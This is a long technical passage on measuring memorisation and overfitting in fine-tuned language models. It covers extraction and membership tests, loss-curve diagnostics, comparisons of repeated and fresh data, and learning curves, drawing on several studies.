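Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable, but a model can pass it and still be unlikely to produce the passage in ordinary use. The correct token only has to be the most probable one at each position. If each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling tokens according to their probabilities reproduces it about once in 120 billion attempts.

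The result of a memorisation test can also depend on tiny differences in probability. Eichin and colleagues tried to reproduce published lists of memorised Pythia passages by prompting the model with 32 tokens and checking the next 32. The model did not reproduce 10–20% of the passages exactly, probably because of small numerical differences between computers and programs. It is therefore best to test the original and fine-tuned models on the same machine with the same software.

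An exact match doesn't prove that the passage was in the training sample. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes retraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch without text that shared runs of 10, 20 or 50 tokens with passages an earlier model had memorised. The new model still completed some of those passages. Over five repeated runs, the number it completed was fairly stable, but the passages themselves often differed. A researcher can estimate how often a model completes text it wasn't trained on by running the same test on held-out documents.

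Exact matching also misses near-copies, because one wrong token is enough to fail. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) therefore also measures partial overlap. It takes every run of four, five or six consecutive tokens in the true continuation and calculates the percentage that appear anywhere in the model's output. A continuation of 20 tokens has 48 such runs. If the model gets only the tenth token wrong, 33 of the 48 still match, for a score of 69%.

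Partial overlap can reveal memorisation earlier, but it is weaker evidence because documents with the same template also share many short runs of text. Borkar and colleagues tried a looser test on a model fine-tuned on computer code and on chat logs. They accepted any continuation that scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap from machine translation. This roughly tripled the number of sequences counted as memorised.

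### One epoch of web text

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens each (128 million tokens in total). The table gives the percentage of sequences that the model memorised.

| Text | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (general web text) | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.16 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
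| The Stack (computer code) | 2.56 | 3.97 | 3.23 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09 | 4.60 | 6.12 |
| Enron (company emails) | 4.59 | 2.94 | 4.11 |

Pythia memorised about 150 of the million FineWeb sequences, compared with about 46,000 from Enron. The FineWeb examples in the paper include cookie notices, a research company's disclaimer, a property site's copyright notice, verses from the Bible and part of the Declaration of Independence. A researcher who makes one pass over a random sample of web text will probably also find that the model memorises few sequences, and that they contain similar kinds of text.

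Duplicates explain much of the difference between the sources. Emails, for example, are full of repeated headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages. The memorised sequences often had near-copies, while nearly all the others were unique. Even on FineWeb, only about 70 of Pythia's 150 memorised sequences remained after Borkar and colleagues removed near-duplicates.

Memorisation also depends on how often shorter runs of text repeat. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with unmemorised ones that had a similar starting loss and were equally easy for the model to learn. They counted how often each sequence's eight-token runs appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning sample. In one group from OpenWebMath, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the rest. Removing near-duplicates from the sample is a good first step, but it leaves boilerplate paragraphs that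 recur in otherwise different documents.

Larger models memorised a greater share of sequences. Across five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share grew with parameter count N as N^0.83 on FineWeb, N^0.43 on The Stack and N^0.39 on WildChat. At these rates, a model ten times larger memorises about 6.8 times as much on FineWeb, 2.7 times as much on The Stack and 2.5 times as much on WildChat. The exponents for The Stack (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.72) and WildChat (0.15 to 0.63) are much less certain than the one for FineWeb (0.74 to 0.92). Even the 14-billion-parameter model memorised only around 0.2% of sequences on FineWeb.

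All of these runs lasted one epoch, so they don't show how quickly memorisation grows with repetition.

### Finding the risky passages before training

Testing random passages is a poor way to find rare memorisation. If 0.015% of sequences are memorised, a random sample of 2,000 would contain none about three times in four. It is more efficient to start with the passages the model is most likely to have memorised.

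Borkar and colleagues predicted which sequences would be memorised, using features computed with only the pretrained model. They measured how well each sequence compressed, how high its loss was, how evenly that loss was spread over the tokens, and how much one small training step on the sequence would lower it. They then trained a classifier on these features, using the results of one fine-tuning run. For Pythia on FineWeb, the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above an unmemorised one 99.7% of the time. The lowest figure for any source was 90.0%, on WildChat.

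On a new sample of a million FineWeb sequences, the riskiest 1% contained 94.6% of those that Pythia went on to memorise. The 1% with the lowest loss under the pretrained model contained 89.1%, and finding them requires no classifier or earlier fine-tuning run. A sample of 50 million tokens contains about 390,000 sequences of 128 tokens. At Pythia's rate, the model would memorise about 59 of them in one epoch, and testing the 3,900 with the lowest starting loss should find about 52 of those. The ranking may work less well after several epochs, when the model has also had time to memorise text with a higher starting loss.

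Most of the flagged sequences are harmless. Pythia memorised fewer than one in a hundred of the riskiest 1% of FineWeb sequences. But Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B again without the flagged sequences and showed that removing them did very little harm. The table gives the percentage of sequences memorised.

| Text | Full sample | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
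|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| PG-19 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| The Stack | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 1.87 |
| WildChat | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 2.90 |

Removing the riskiest 1% of FineWeb left the held-out perplexity unchanged at 18.39, and removing 10% raised it to 18.45 (about 0.003 nats). The largest increase on any source was 1.6%. For ordinary web text, removing the riskiest examples therefore prevents most memorisation in a single epoch with little increase in perplexity. It is much less effective for code and conversations, where the model still memorised more than half as much after 10% of the sample was removed.

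### Memorisation before the lowest held-out loss

Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs, on at most 5,000 examples from each dataset. The datasets included news articles, medical abstracts and general instructions. After every epoch, the researchers gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20.

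Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before held-out perplexity reached its lowest point, so stopping at that point doesn't prevent memorisation. When Slack and Al Moubayed instead chose the epoch with the best task performance, the model had memorised less, but its held-out perplexity was higher.

They also tried stopping training once the average partial-overlap score on the training sample passed 20. The score works as a warning because examples that the model went on to memorise usually had a higher score in the epoch before it first reproduced them exactly. The next table shows the results, averaged over question answering, summarisation and instruction data. Task loss is how many points performance fell below the best result from ordinary fine-tuning.

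| Model | Memorised, ordinary fine-tuning | Memorised, overlap stopping | Task loss | Memorised, overlap penalty | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.4 | 3.7% | 5.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.0% | 7.2% | 7.4 | 4.8% | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 7.6% | 7.5 | 4.9% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 8.7 | 5.4% | 4.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 8.0 | 6.5% | 4.3 |
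| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.9 | 7.4% | 5.0 |

Stopping early cut memorisation by more than half, to an average of 8.29%, but task performance fell by an average of 7.80 points. Slack and Al Moubayed call this loss minimal, which seems an understatement. Many researchers would not accept it unless the text was sensitive.

The last two columns show results for a penalty added to the training loss when the fine-tuned model gives a short run of tokens a much higher probability than the pretrained model does. The penalty worked better than stopping early, with an average of 5.45% memorised and 4.95 points lost, but it requires running the pretrained model alongside the one in training. Goldfish loss, an existing method that leaves some tokens out of the training loss, gave similar averages of 6.05% and 5.18 points.

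These percentages are not comparable with those of Borkar and colleagues. A 20-token continuation is much easier to reproduce than a 50-token one, and Slack and Al Moubayed do not report leaving out passages that the pretrained model could already complete. They chose the threshold of 20 after trying several values on these datasets. Text with many templates could pass it before any fine-tuning, so it is worth first measuring the score on the original model and on held-out text.

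### Invented documents

With real web text, it is hard to know what the pretrained model has already learnt. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *FictionalQA* by having GPT-4o write 1,500 documents about 100 invented events, in the style of news articles, blogs, social media posts, encyclopedia entries and corporate manuals. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches with about 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, and checked whether the models could generate the last 50 tokens of each invented document.

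Before fine-tuning, the exact-match rate was close to zero. It rose with each epoch over the training documents, until the strongest models could reproduce the ending of every one. On held-out invented documents the rate stayed near zero, so the models had learnt the specific wording of the documents they trained on.

The held-out loss fell and then rose. For part of the first 500 steps (fewer than five epochs), the loss fell on both the training and the held-out documents. The strongest models reached complete memorisation only much later. The held-out loss fell slightly further when the held-out documents described the same events as the training documents.

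The benefit depended on the amount of other text in the batch. When invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the batch, the models memorised them without first showing any visible improvement on held-out documents. The models also showed almost no such improvement when they trained on a small set of structured fact sheets instead of full documents. Models trained on the fact sheets did worst on multiple-choice questions about the events, even though their training loss was close to zero, so memorising a text doesn't guarantee that a model can use the facts in it.

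Better answers don't prove that the model has learnt the facts, either. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents about two-thirds of the events, its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about those events, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the events left out of training. Most of the gain must therefore have come from general patterns in the invented documents and questions.

### Planted strings and membership tests

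To test for memorisation, a researcher can plant random strings, often called canaries, in the sample before training. A random 16-digit number can't be predicted from other text, so a model that hasn't trained on it can't do better than an average loss of 36.8 nats for the whole number. A clearly lower loss on the planted numbers is therefore direct evidence of memorisation. The researcher can also compare the loss on each planted number with the losses on 1,023 other random numbers that were not in the sample. If the model had learnt nothing, the planted number would have the lowest loss only about once in 1,024 tries.

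Planting some strings of random digits once in the training data and others 4 or 16 times shows how memorisation grows with repetition. A string with c copies appears c × R times in R epochs. The test is sensitive and easy to interpret, but random digits are much harder to learn than ordinary sentences, so the result doesn't predict how many real passages the model will memorise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose realistic documents partly for this reason. The planted strings remain in the trained model, so they should not contain anything confidential.

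Membership tests are used to judge whether a particular document was in the training sample, without requiring the model to reproduce it. In the simplest test, the researcher measures how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each document and guesses that those with the largest drops were in the sample. Measuring the drop from the pretrained model's loss is important because some documents are easy for any model to predict.

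Suppose the loss falls by an average of 0.3 nats on training documents and 0.1 on held-out ones, and the drops in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A randomly chosen training document would then show a larger drop than a randomly chosen held-out document about 92% of the time. If the model had learnt nothing specific to the training documents, the figure would be 50%.

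This test can detect a document's influence long before the model can reproduce the text. But a positive result doesn't mean that anyone could recover the text, and it can be wrong for documents that resemble the training sample. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that membership tests have generally worked poorly on large pretraining corpora, because documents inside and outside the corpus overlap heavily. A researcher doing fine-tuning has the advantage of knowing exactly which documents were in the sample, and can compare them with held-out documents from the same source. Near-duplicates across the two sets would make the measured difference too small.

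### When memorisation matters

A model that reproduces a single medical record or password can do harm, even if its average rate of memorisation is low. The Enron results suggest that limiting training to one epoch does not protect private text well enough. The safest approach is to remove private details before training. If that is impossible, researchers should test the passages that contain them directly and consider carefully who gets access to the model. They should test the exact checkpoint that others will use, because models keep forgetting some passages and memorising others during training.

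Copyright can matter for similar reasons, particularly if the researcher publishes the model or uses it to generate text. Most documents in a web sample are under copyright, even when they are free to read. An exact-match test can find long copied passages, but it misses near-copies, which may also infringe copyright.

Memorisation can also make a model look more capable than it is if the sample contains questions from a benchmark the researcher uses later. The held-out loss may still be normal, because only a few documents are affected. Reworded questions can inflate the score too, and an exact-match test won't find them.

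For many experiments on public web text, however, memorisation makes little difference. Someone who removes layer normalisation from GPT-2 wants to know whether the altered model still predicts new text well, and it does no harm if the model has also memorised a cookie notice. Held-out loss is then a better guide to the number of epochs than the exact-match rate.

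## Telling overfitting from useful repetition

A model can memorise parts of its training sample and still get better at predicting new text, so an extraction test can't show whether the extra epochs helped. Loss curves are better evidence, although most of the warning signs in them can also have harmless causes.

### A gap between training and held-out loss

A gap between training loss and held-out loss usually appears first, because from the second epoch on the model is predicting passages it has already trained on. This happens in any run where the model learns something from individual passages, including runs that go well. In an invented example, training loss falls from 2.60 to 2.30 nats between the first and fourth epochs, while held-out loss falls from 2.62 to 2.50. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20 nats, but the model is 0.12 nats better on new text.

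How the losses are measured also affects the gap. Most programs report the training loss on each batch just before the model trains on it, often with dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network) turned on, but measure held-out loss with dropout off. This makes the training loss look too high and can hide a gap. It is best to score a fixed set of training documents and the held-out documents at the same checkpoint, without dropout, and subtract any gap the model had before fine-tuning.

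### Held-out loss that turns upward

A single high held-out loss isn't enough to show overfitting, especially if each evaluation uses new held-out text. A sustained rise in held-out loss while training loss keeps falling is much stronger evidence.

If the loss rises during the first epoch, repetition can't be the cause unless the sample contains many duplicates. The learning rate is a more likely cause, since the loss can jump while the rate warms up and recover afterward.

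Task scores can also get worse before they improve. Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked solutions to maths problems. The model's scores on several tests of coding, science and instruction following fell early in training, then rose above their original level by the end of eight epochs. Someone who stopped during the dip would have wrongly concluded that the model had trained for too long.

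### Training loss that drops at each new epoch

In 2023, many people who fine-tuned language models noticed that training loss fell suddenly whenever a new epoch began. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, trained a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. Its training loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and to under 0.2 after the second, but hardly changed during the second and third epochs. They suspected a bug in the training program until other developers reported the same pattern with their own programs.

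Howard and Whitaker concluded that the model could learn to recognise a question after training on it once. They tested this by training for two epochs with the data in the same order and a learning rate that rose and fell within each epoch. Consistent with memorisation, training loss in the second epoch fell sharply on batches first trained on at a high learning rate and rose again on those first trained on at a low rate.

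A drop in training loss at the start of the second epoch is normal, because the model has by then trained on every passage once. During the first epoch, the program scores each passage before the model trains on it. The size of the drop therefore reflects how much the model learned about those exact passages. The held-out loss at the same steps shows whether the model also got better or worse at predicting other text.

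Reshuffling the data between epochs can add a sawtooth pattern to the loss curve, in which the loss drops at the start of each epoch and then gradually rises. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, reproduced this pattern by training small versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, from scratch on up to 269 megabytes of text. After a reshuffle, the model sees some passages from the end of the previous epoch again almost immediately. For example, with a dataset of 50 million tokens and batches of 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the last batch of one epoch and the first of the next share about five sequences on average, whereas batches within an epoch share none.

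The sawtooth nearly vanished when Liu and Ma kept the order fixed. It was stronger in larger models and when Adam, the usual optimiser, gave less weight to older gradient sizes. They found the same pattern in a simple minimisation problem without a language model, so the sawtooth isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, though they could not fully explain it.

A smooth training loss doesn't rule out overfitting either. Liu and Ma found that the steps at epoch boundaries disappear when the program draws passages at random with replacement. nanoGPT draws its training text from random positions in much the same way, so it has no epoch boundaries and its loss curve won't show these steps, however often the text repeats.

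### Rising confidence in wrong predictions

A model's held-out loss can rise even if its best guesses are as good as before. Suppose its first choice for the next token is right half the time, and it always gives that token a probability of 50%. If further training raises this probability to 95% and shrinks the others in proportion, the model is still right half the time, but its loss rises by 0.83 nats because it now gives the correct token at most 5% whenever its first choice is wrong.

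To detect this, a researcher can compare the average probability the model gives its first choice on held-out text with how often that choice is correct. If the probability rises well above the accuracy, the model is overconfident. Dividing all its raw scores by a single number, called the temperature, makes the predictions less extreme. The researcher chooses the temperature on half of the held-out documents and measures the loss on the other half. If the loss returns to its earlier minimum, most of the rise came from overconfidence. The model has still overfitted, and without this correction its probabilities are worse than they were at that minimum.

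### Higher loss on a second source

A rise in loss on a second source, such as the pretraining text, is the weakest sign of harm from repetition, because it can happen without any repetition. In the GPT-2 control runs, this loss rose even though the runs did not complete one epoch. The loss on the second source becomes informative when the researcher can compare it with the loss from a run of the same length on fresh text.

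### Three runs that settle the question

All these signs describe a single run, so they can't show what would have happened without the repetition. For that, the researcher needs to fine-tune the same pretrained model three times:

- **repeated run:** R epochs over U unique tokens;
- **fresh run:** one epoch over R × U unique tokens;
- **short run:** one epoch over the same U tokens as the repeated run.

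The repeated and fresh runs take the same number of steps, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. The short run takes only 1/R as many steps. It needs its own complete schedule, so an early checkpoint from the repeated run is no substitute. The researcher scores all three models on the same held-out documents and calculates

gain from repetition = loss of short run − loss of repeated run

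excess loss = loss of repeated run − loss of fresh run

The next table uses invented losses for four epochs over 50 million tokens of patent filings.

| Result | Repeated run | Fresh run | Short run | Gain from repetition | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful repetition | 2.42 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Wasted repetition | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Harmful repetition | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.60 | −0.11 | 0.31 |

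When repetition is useful, the three extra epochs bring 90% of the improvement that fresh text would have brought. When it is wasted, they quadruple the computation without improving the model. When it is harmful, the researcher should have stopped earlier. A researcher who had only the repeated and fresh runs would find a positive excess loss in all three cases, so they could not tell whether the extra epochs had helped.

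*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares training on repeated data with training on fresh data to study how neural networks generalise. In realistic settings, the two usually gave similar test performance, but the difference was larger for small samples.

The fresh run also shows whether the model had anything left to learn. For ordinary web text, its loss may be only about 0.01 nats lower than the short run's, as the later part of Heimersheim's control run suggests. In that case, extra epochs can't help much either, and the only question is whether they do harm. Differences this small can also come from chance, so it is worth repeating at least one run with a different random seed.

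With 50 million unique tokens and four epochs, the three runs process 450 million tokens in total, slightly less than Heimersheim's two-hour run on GPT-2 Small. If the source has no more text, the researcher can shrink the experiment and compare four epochs over a quarter of the sample with one epoch over all of it. This may overstate the harm of repeating the full sample, since repetition usually does more harm when the sample is smaller.

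Results from one kind of text may not apply to another. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on a mixture with a fixed share of specialised text, and replaced some of the unique tokens in that share with repeats. Unique text was always better, but the harm from repetition varied. For mathematics, using each token four times raised the held-out loss only slightly. For Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but heavier repetition raised the loss substantially.

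### Forgetting, a high learning rate and leakage

The three runs also help distinguish overfitting from forgetting. If the loss on the pretraining text rises by the same amount in the repeated and fresh runs, repetition isn't the cause, and the researcher should try replay or a lower learning rate. If it rises more in the repeated run, fewer epochs should help as well.

A learning rate that is too high also harms the fresh run, and the training loss may stall or rise. The simplest check is to repeat the run at a third of the rate. How many epochs are safe also depends on the learning rate and its schedule. Ren and colleagues tested this by doubling the training in their maths experiment to 16 epochs. With a peak rate of 5 × 10^−5 and cosine decay, most scores were stable or kept improving. When they kept the rate constant, some scores outside maths fell late in training. A constant rate of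 10^−4 lowered scores widely, including in maths.

Training text that leaks into the held-out set can hide overfitting. Suppose 5% of the held-out documents also occur in the training sample. Over several epochs, the loss on these copies falls from 2.60 to 0.60, while the loss on the other documents rises from 2.60 to 2.68. The average falls to 2.58, so the model seems to improve although it has become worse on new text. The leak is easy to spot in the per-document losses, because a few will have fallen far more than the rest.

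| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss is below held-out loss, and both are falling | Useful repetition | Keep training and watch the held-out loss |
| The original model already has a gap | The training and held-out documents differ | Draw the split again |
| Held-out loss rises after the first epoch while training loss falls | Overfitting | Compare the repeated, fresh and short runs |
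| Held-out loss rises during the first epoch, or both losses rise | Learning rate too high | Repeat at a third of the rate |
| Training loss drops at each new epoch | Memory of individual passages, or reshuffling | Look at the held-out loss at the same steps |
| Held-out loss rises but accuracy on the next token is stable | Overconfidence | Adjust the temperature and measure again |
| Only the loss on a second source rises | Forgetting, or drift towards the sample's style | Score the fresh run on the same source |
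| Held-out loss keeps falling for many epochs, with almost no gap | Leakage | Remove near-duplicates and score again |

### When held-out loss rises but results improve

Several studies have found that a model can get better at its task long after its held-out loss has started to rise. An early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but human ratings kept improving, as did the scores from a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

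The reward model overfitted in a single epoch when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons between answers, because each answer appeared in up to eight of them. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and made the model more accurate on held-out comparisons.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on long step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied the number of different examples. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the comparison did not favour repetition. The table gives average accuracy on two years of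 AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

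Training Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs more than doubled its accuracy compared with training for one, even though held-out loss rose substantially. The gains stopped at about the point where the model's top prediction matched almost every token in its training examples. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using this as a signal to stop. The two Qwen models got worse with further repetition, and the smaller one peaked at eight epochs.

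Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 99% after 16. Of the answers it finished, 43% were correct after one epoch and 41% after 16. This comparison is imperfect because the single-epoch model may have finished mostly the easier questions, but it suggests that the model learned to finish its reasoning more than it learned science. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones.

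Ren and colleagues found a similar advantage with Qwen3-14B-Base. Eight epochs over about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch over 20,000, with the same batch size and number of steps. Eight epochs over the full 20,000, with batches eight times larger, gave 66.0%, so more varied examples helped too.

The advantage also depends on the format of the solutions. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compares 64 epochs over 6,000 examples with one epoch over the same examples, using two compressed reasoning formats, "composed" and "implicit". Repetition improved results for composed reasoning but worsened them for implicit reasoning.

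Nobody has fully explained why repetition helps. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose that chance irregularities in a small dataset make the weights in some layers grow faster, which speeds up learning. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks such as modular addition, and even a small dataset with random labels produced a similar speed-up. Adjusting the initial weight size or learning rate of individual layers removed much of the advantage. None of these tasks involved natural text, so this is only a possible explanation for language models.

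### Better writing from a worse language model

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models until their training loss was almost zero. They trained for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. The models then continued the openings of stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles, and human judges compared these continuations with the original text.

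With greedy decoding, judges rated the longer continuations from Llama 3.1 8B as equal to or better than the original text 25.6% of the time before this training and 42.9% afterwards. Much of this improvement came from reducing the repetition that greedy decoding tends to produce. When the untrained model picked randomly among its more likely tokens, it scored 38.5%, so the advantage over ordinary use was much smaller.

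Fewer than 2% of the trained models' texts contained a run of more than ten tokens copied from their sample. But the models' probabilities had become much less accurate. The average probability Llama gave its top choice for the next token rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity on the original texts rose from 13.1 to 103, or by about 2.1 nats per token. In one example, the model gave "Manchester" almost no chance of being the next word, then gave "United" a 92.8% chance once "Manchester" had appeared.

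### Costs that the main score misses

Repetition can harm a model in ways that its task score doesn't show. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths solutions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one run, perplexity on the reference solutions rose to 16 by the end of 20 epochs, while accuracy stayed above 70%.

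They compared checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of another run, trained at a higher learning rate. The two had similar accuracy on GSM8K, but the later one had a perplexity about 4.5 times as high and was worse in several other ways:

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy on less familiar maths tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
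| Calibration error (difference between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Chance that a loss-based membership test ranks a training example above an unseen one | 58.5% | 72.2% |

The later model's answers were also less varied, so giving it several tries at a problem helped less. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs and choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy among those with acceptable perplexity. They also found that averaging the parameters from epochs 3 and 10 gave better accuracy than either checkpoint on both GSM8K and the less familiar tests.

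Another problem may not appear until someone trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct maths solutions, then trained the same adapter for one epoch on unrelated everyday instructions. The three versions in the table had the same number of updates in the maths stage.

| Maths solutions in training | Accuracy after maths training | Accuracy after the unrelated training |
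|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The last row shows that the repeated wording caused the damage, since a model trained repeatedly on the same few problems with new solutions lost no accuracy. The loss varied a lot between runs, and five updates of further reasoning training reversed nearly all of it. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new adapter also prevented the loss in this test, but not in a harsher one.

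### Why web text is different

In these studies, repetition mostly seems to have taught the models to use abilities they already had. Sheikh's original model solved 94.7% of the test problems when the prompt made it reason first, but it reasoned unprompted in only 39% of its answers. After training, it did so every time. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a habit like this, and repeating them makes the habit more reliable.

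Held-out loss depends on exact wording, so it is a poor measure of how well a model has learned a format or skill. Each update raises the probability of the training example's wording and lowers that of the alternatives. The model can therefore get worse at predicting someone else's solution to a maths problem while still reaching the right answer with its own solution. Researchers should instead test the format or skill directly on held-out prompts and use that score to choose the number of epochs.

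When the goal is to model web text, the task is to give accurate probabilities for the next token on a new page. Held-out loss measures exactly that, and there is no separate answer to score. Removing layer normalisation raised GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.034 nats, and someone measuring a difference that small can't accept a larger rise from repetition just because the model writes better stories. If held-out loss on web text still rises once noise, learning rate and mismatched documents have been ruled out, the run has gone on for too many epochs.

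## Judging whether a small sample is enough

Choosing the right number of epochs gets the most out of a sample, but it doesn't show whether a larger sample would have given a different result. More text nearly always lowers the loss a little, so the researcher should decide before the first run how large a change in the result would matter. A sample is large enough if more text would change the result by no more than that amount.

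The researcher also has to state how much more text. Twice as much is a practical choice:

loss with U tokens − loss with 2U tokens ≤ tolerance

Anyone with more text can check this directly by training on the larger sample. A stricter requirement is that even unlimited text would not lower the loss by more than the tolerance. Checking that requires extrapolation and is much harder.

The tolerance should depend on the size of the effect under study. Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small raised its loss by 0.034 nats, so a change of 0.01 wouldn't affect that conclusion, but one of 0.03 might. That increase is also a difference between two models fine-tuned on the same text. More text would probably lower both losses by similar amounts, so the difference may settle well before either loss does. The tolerance should apply to the number that will appear in the paper.

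### Why no fixed number of tokens works

Extra text helps more when the model still has more to learn from it. When O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 5,000 to 15,000 on two of their business tasks, held-out loss fell by about 20% on one and 8% on the other. Each run lasted one epoch, so the larger samples also meant three times as many updates, which may explain part of the gain.

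The percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is evidence against a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The ratio also varied between the runs that removed layer normalisation, which used about 1.3 tokens per parameter for GPT-2 Small and less than 0.3 for GPT-2 XL. The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is for dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and text when training from scratch.

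Tasks differ even more than these two did in how much data they need. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 to 5,000 examples from each of 30 tasks. On some tasks, accuracy rose with as few as 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the sample reached a certain size and then rose sharply. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicted which tasks needed more examples.

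For models trained from scratch, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes an explanation for why the loss falls faster with more text on some corpora than on others. It predicts the rate from two properties of the corpus: how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The loss of GPT-2-style models trained on parts of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, followed the predicted kind of curve.

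The same curve can also justify different sample sizes, depending on what the model is for. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a very simple language model from scratch on samples that doubled in size. With about 30% of the text, the model reached about 90% of the accuracy it reached with all of it. That may be enough for a rough prototype, but not for comparing losses that differ by a few hundredths of a nat.

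### How to measure a learning curve

A learning curve plots held-out loss against the number of unique tokens. For a sample of web text, the procedure is:

1. Score every run on the same 2,000 held-out documents, which keeps the sampling error of a difference to about 0.001 nats.
2. Shuffle the corpus and take the first 25 million tokens, then the first 50, 100 and 200 million. Each sample contains all the smaller ones, so less of the difference between sizes is due to chance.
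3. Repeat this with separate parts of the corpus and a different random seed each time.
4. Train on each sample until the held-out loss has clearly passed its lowest point, and keep the best checkpoint.
5. Average the losses at each size and fit a curve.

The usual curve is

L(U) = a × U^(−b) + c

Here c is the loss that would remain with unlimited text of the same kind. The exponent b determines how quickly returns diminish, as in the earlier scaling laws.

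Repeating the runs matters because the losses vary with both the documents drawn and the random seed. With d independent draws and s seeds for each, the variance of the average loss is

variance = (variance between draws) / d + (variance between seeds) / (d × s)

For a fixed number of runs, drawing a new sample for every seed gives the smallest error. Running several seeds on the same sample is mainly useful for measuring how much of the variation comes from the seed.

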